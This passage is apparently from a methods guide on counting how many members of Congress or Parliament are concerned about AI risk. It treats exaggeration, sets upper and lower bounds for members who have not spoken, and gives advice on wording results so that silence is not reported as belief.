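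A small amount of exaggeration can seriously distort a count of worried members. Suppose that 60 of a parliament's 200 members are concerned and 20% of them, or 12, say so. If 5% of the other 140 also voice concern, that adds seven people, so 37% of the 19 members who voice concern don't mean it. Those seven barely change the chance that a silent member is concerned, which rises from 26% to 27%.

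A sincere statement can still sound stronger than the belief behind it. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has said that experts' fears of human extinction deserve attention "even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance". A coder should record this remark as concern about extinction, but the remark doesn't show that Beyer thinks extinction is likely.

Politicians may also support a goal in general but resist what it would require. Westlake and Willis found that MPs who advocated climate action often warned against moving too fast and called this caution "pragmatism". The University of Bath's *Politicians now talk of climate ‘pragmatism’ to delay action* describes this language as a way to hold two positions at once. An MP could hold both sincerely, fearing both climate change and a voter backlash against rapid measures.

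To look for exaggeration, a researcher could check whether members give the same warning to audiences that don't want to hear it, such as AI investors, and whether they keep giving it after power changes hands. If Democrats who warned about AI under President Trump stopped under a Democratic president, opposition to Trump was probably part of why they had warned about it, although some might trust the new president more.

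### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers can calculate limits on the number of concerned members without guessing what silent members think. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for data with missing answers. If everyone who has taken a position is telling the truth, then:

lowest possible share = members who voiced concern / all members

highest possible share = (members who voiced concern + silent members) / all members

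The gap between the limits equals the share of members who are silent. Roe found no substantial quotations about AI alone for 151 of the 535 members of Congress, so the gap is about 28 percentage points. Mathur classified 256 members and left out 279, so her gap is about 52 points.

Mathur's percentages suggest that roughly 90 of the 256 were critical of AI. The share of Congress that was critical could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Further assumptions can narrow that range:

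| Assumption | Possible share critical of AI | How defensible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public positions are truthful | 17–69% | Reasonable for most members, but some exaggerate or hide their views |
| Also, silent members are no more likely to be critical than those who spoke | 17–35% | Plausible if critics are keener to talk, wrong if they are afraid to |
| Also, at least half of all critical members have said so (instead of the previous assumption) | 17–34% | Needs separate evidence of how often critics speak |
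| Also, silent members have the same views as those who spoke (instead of either) | 35% | Weak, because members who discuss AI probably differ from those who don't |

These limits are for criticism of AI in general. The gap between them is much wider for catastrophic risk, because most members who have talked about AI have not mentioned catastrophe, and so are silent on it along with Roe's 151 members without quotations. For the next Congress, Amram's 162 members with an A or a B would put the lower limit at 30%. If 50 others had explicitly dismissed the danger, the upper limit would still be 91%. To reduce the upper limit, researchers need to count dismissals as carefully as warnings.

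The way readers interpret silence can favour either side. SEJ's *123 House And Senate Republicans Deny Climate Science* reports a count by the liberal Center for American Progress based on lawmakers' public statements. A reader might assume that the other 412 members accepted the science, though some may never have mentioned it. By contrast, in counts of members worried about AI, readers tend to assume silent members are unconcerned.

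Evidence about silent members would narrow the range better than an assumption about them. If a researcher chose 30 of Mathur's 279 unclassified members at random and all of them answered a confidential question honestly, the 52-point gap would shrink to a margin of error of about nine points either way. Each refusal would widen the range. Honesty matters as much as willingness to answer, because without it neither public statements nor interviews can limit the range.

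### Wording the result

A headline or summary can undo a careful count by turning silence into a belief. More accurate wording describes what the researchers searched for and found:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "She doesn't believe AI could cause extinction" | "She has not said publicly that AI could cause extinction, in the sources we searched up to June" |
| "Only 20 members take AGI seriously" | "We found statements taking AGI seriously from about 20 members, and no substantial statements about AI from 151" |
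| "Most members are secretly worried" | "Some members have expressed worry in private, but nobody has measured how many" |
| "He believes AI could kill everyone" | "He has said that AI could kill everyone" |

Writing that a politician "does not believe" a claim is appropriate when she has rejected it, and even then "has said that she does not believe" it is safer.

Silence should have its own category in the results, separate from "unconcerned" and "mixed". Ideally, a database would distinguish members who have discussed AI without mentioning catastrophic risk from those with no statements about AI, since members who discuss AI have passed up more chances to raise the risk. Members whose records the researchers haven't searched properly belong in a third group, labelled "not known".
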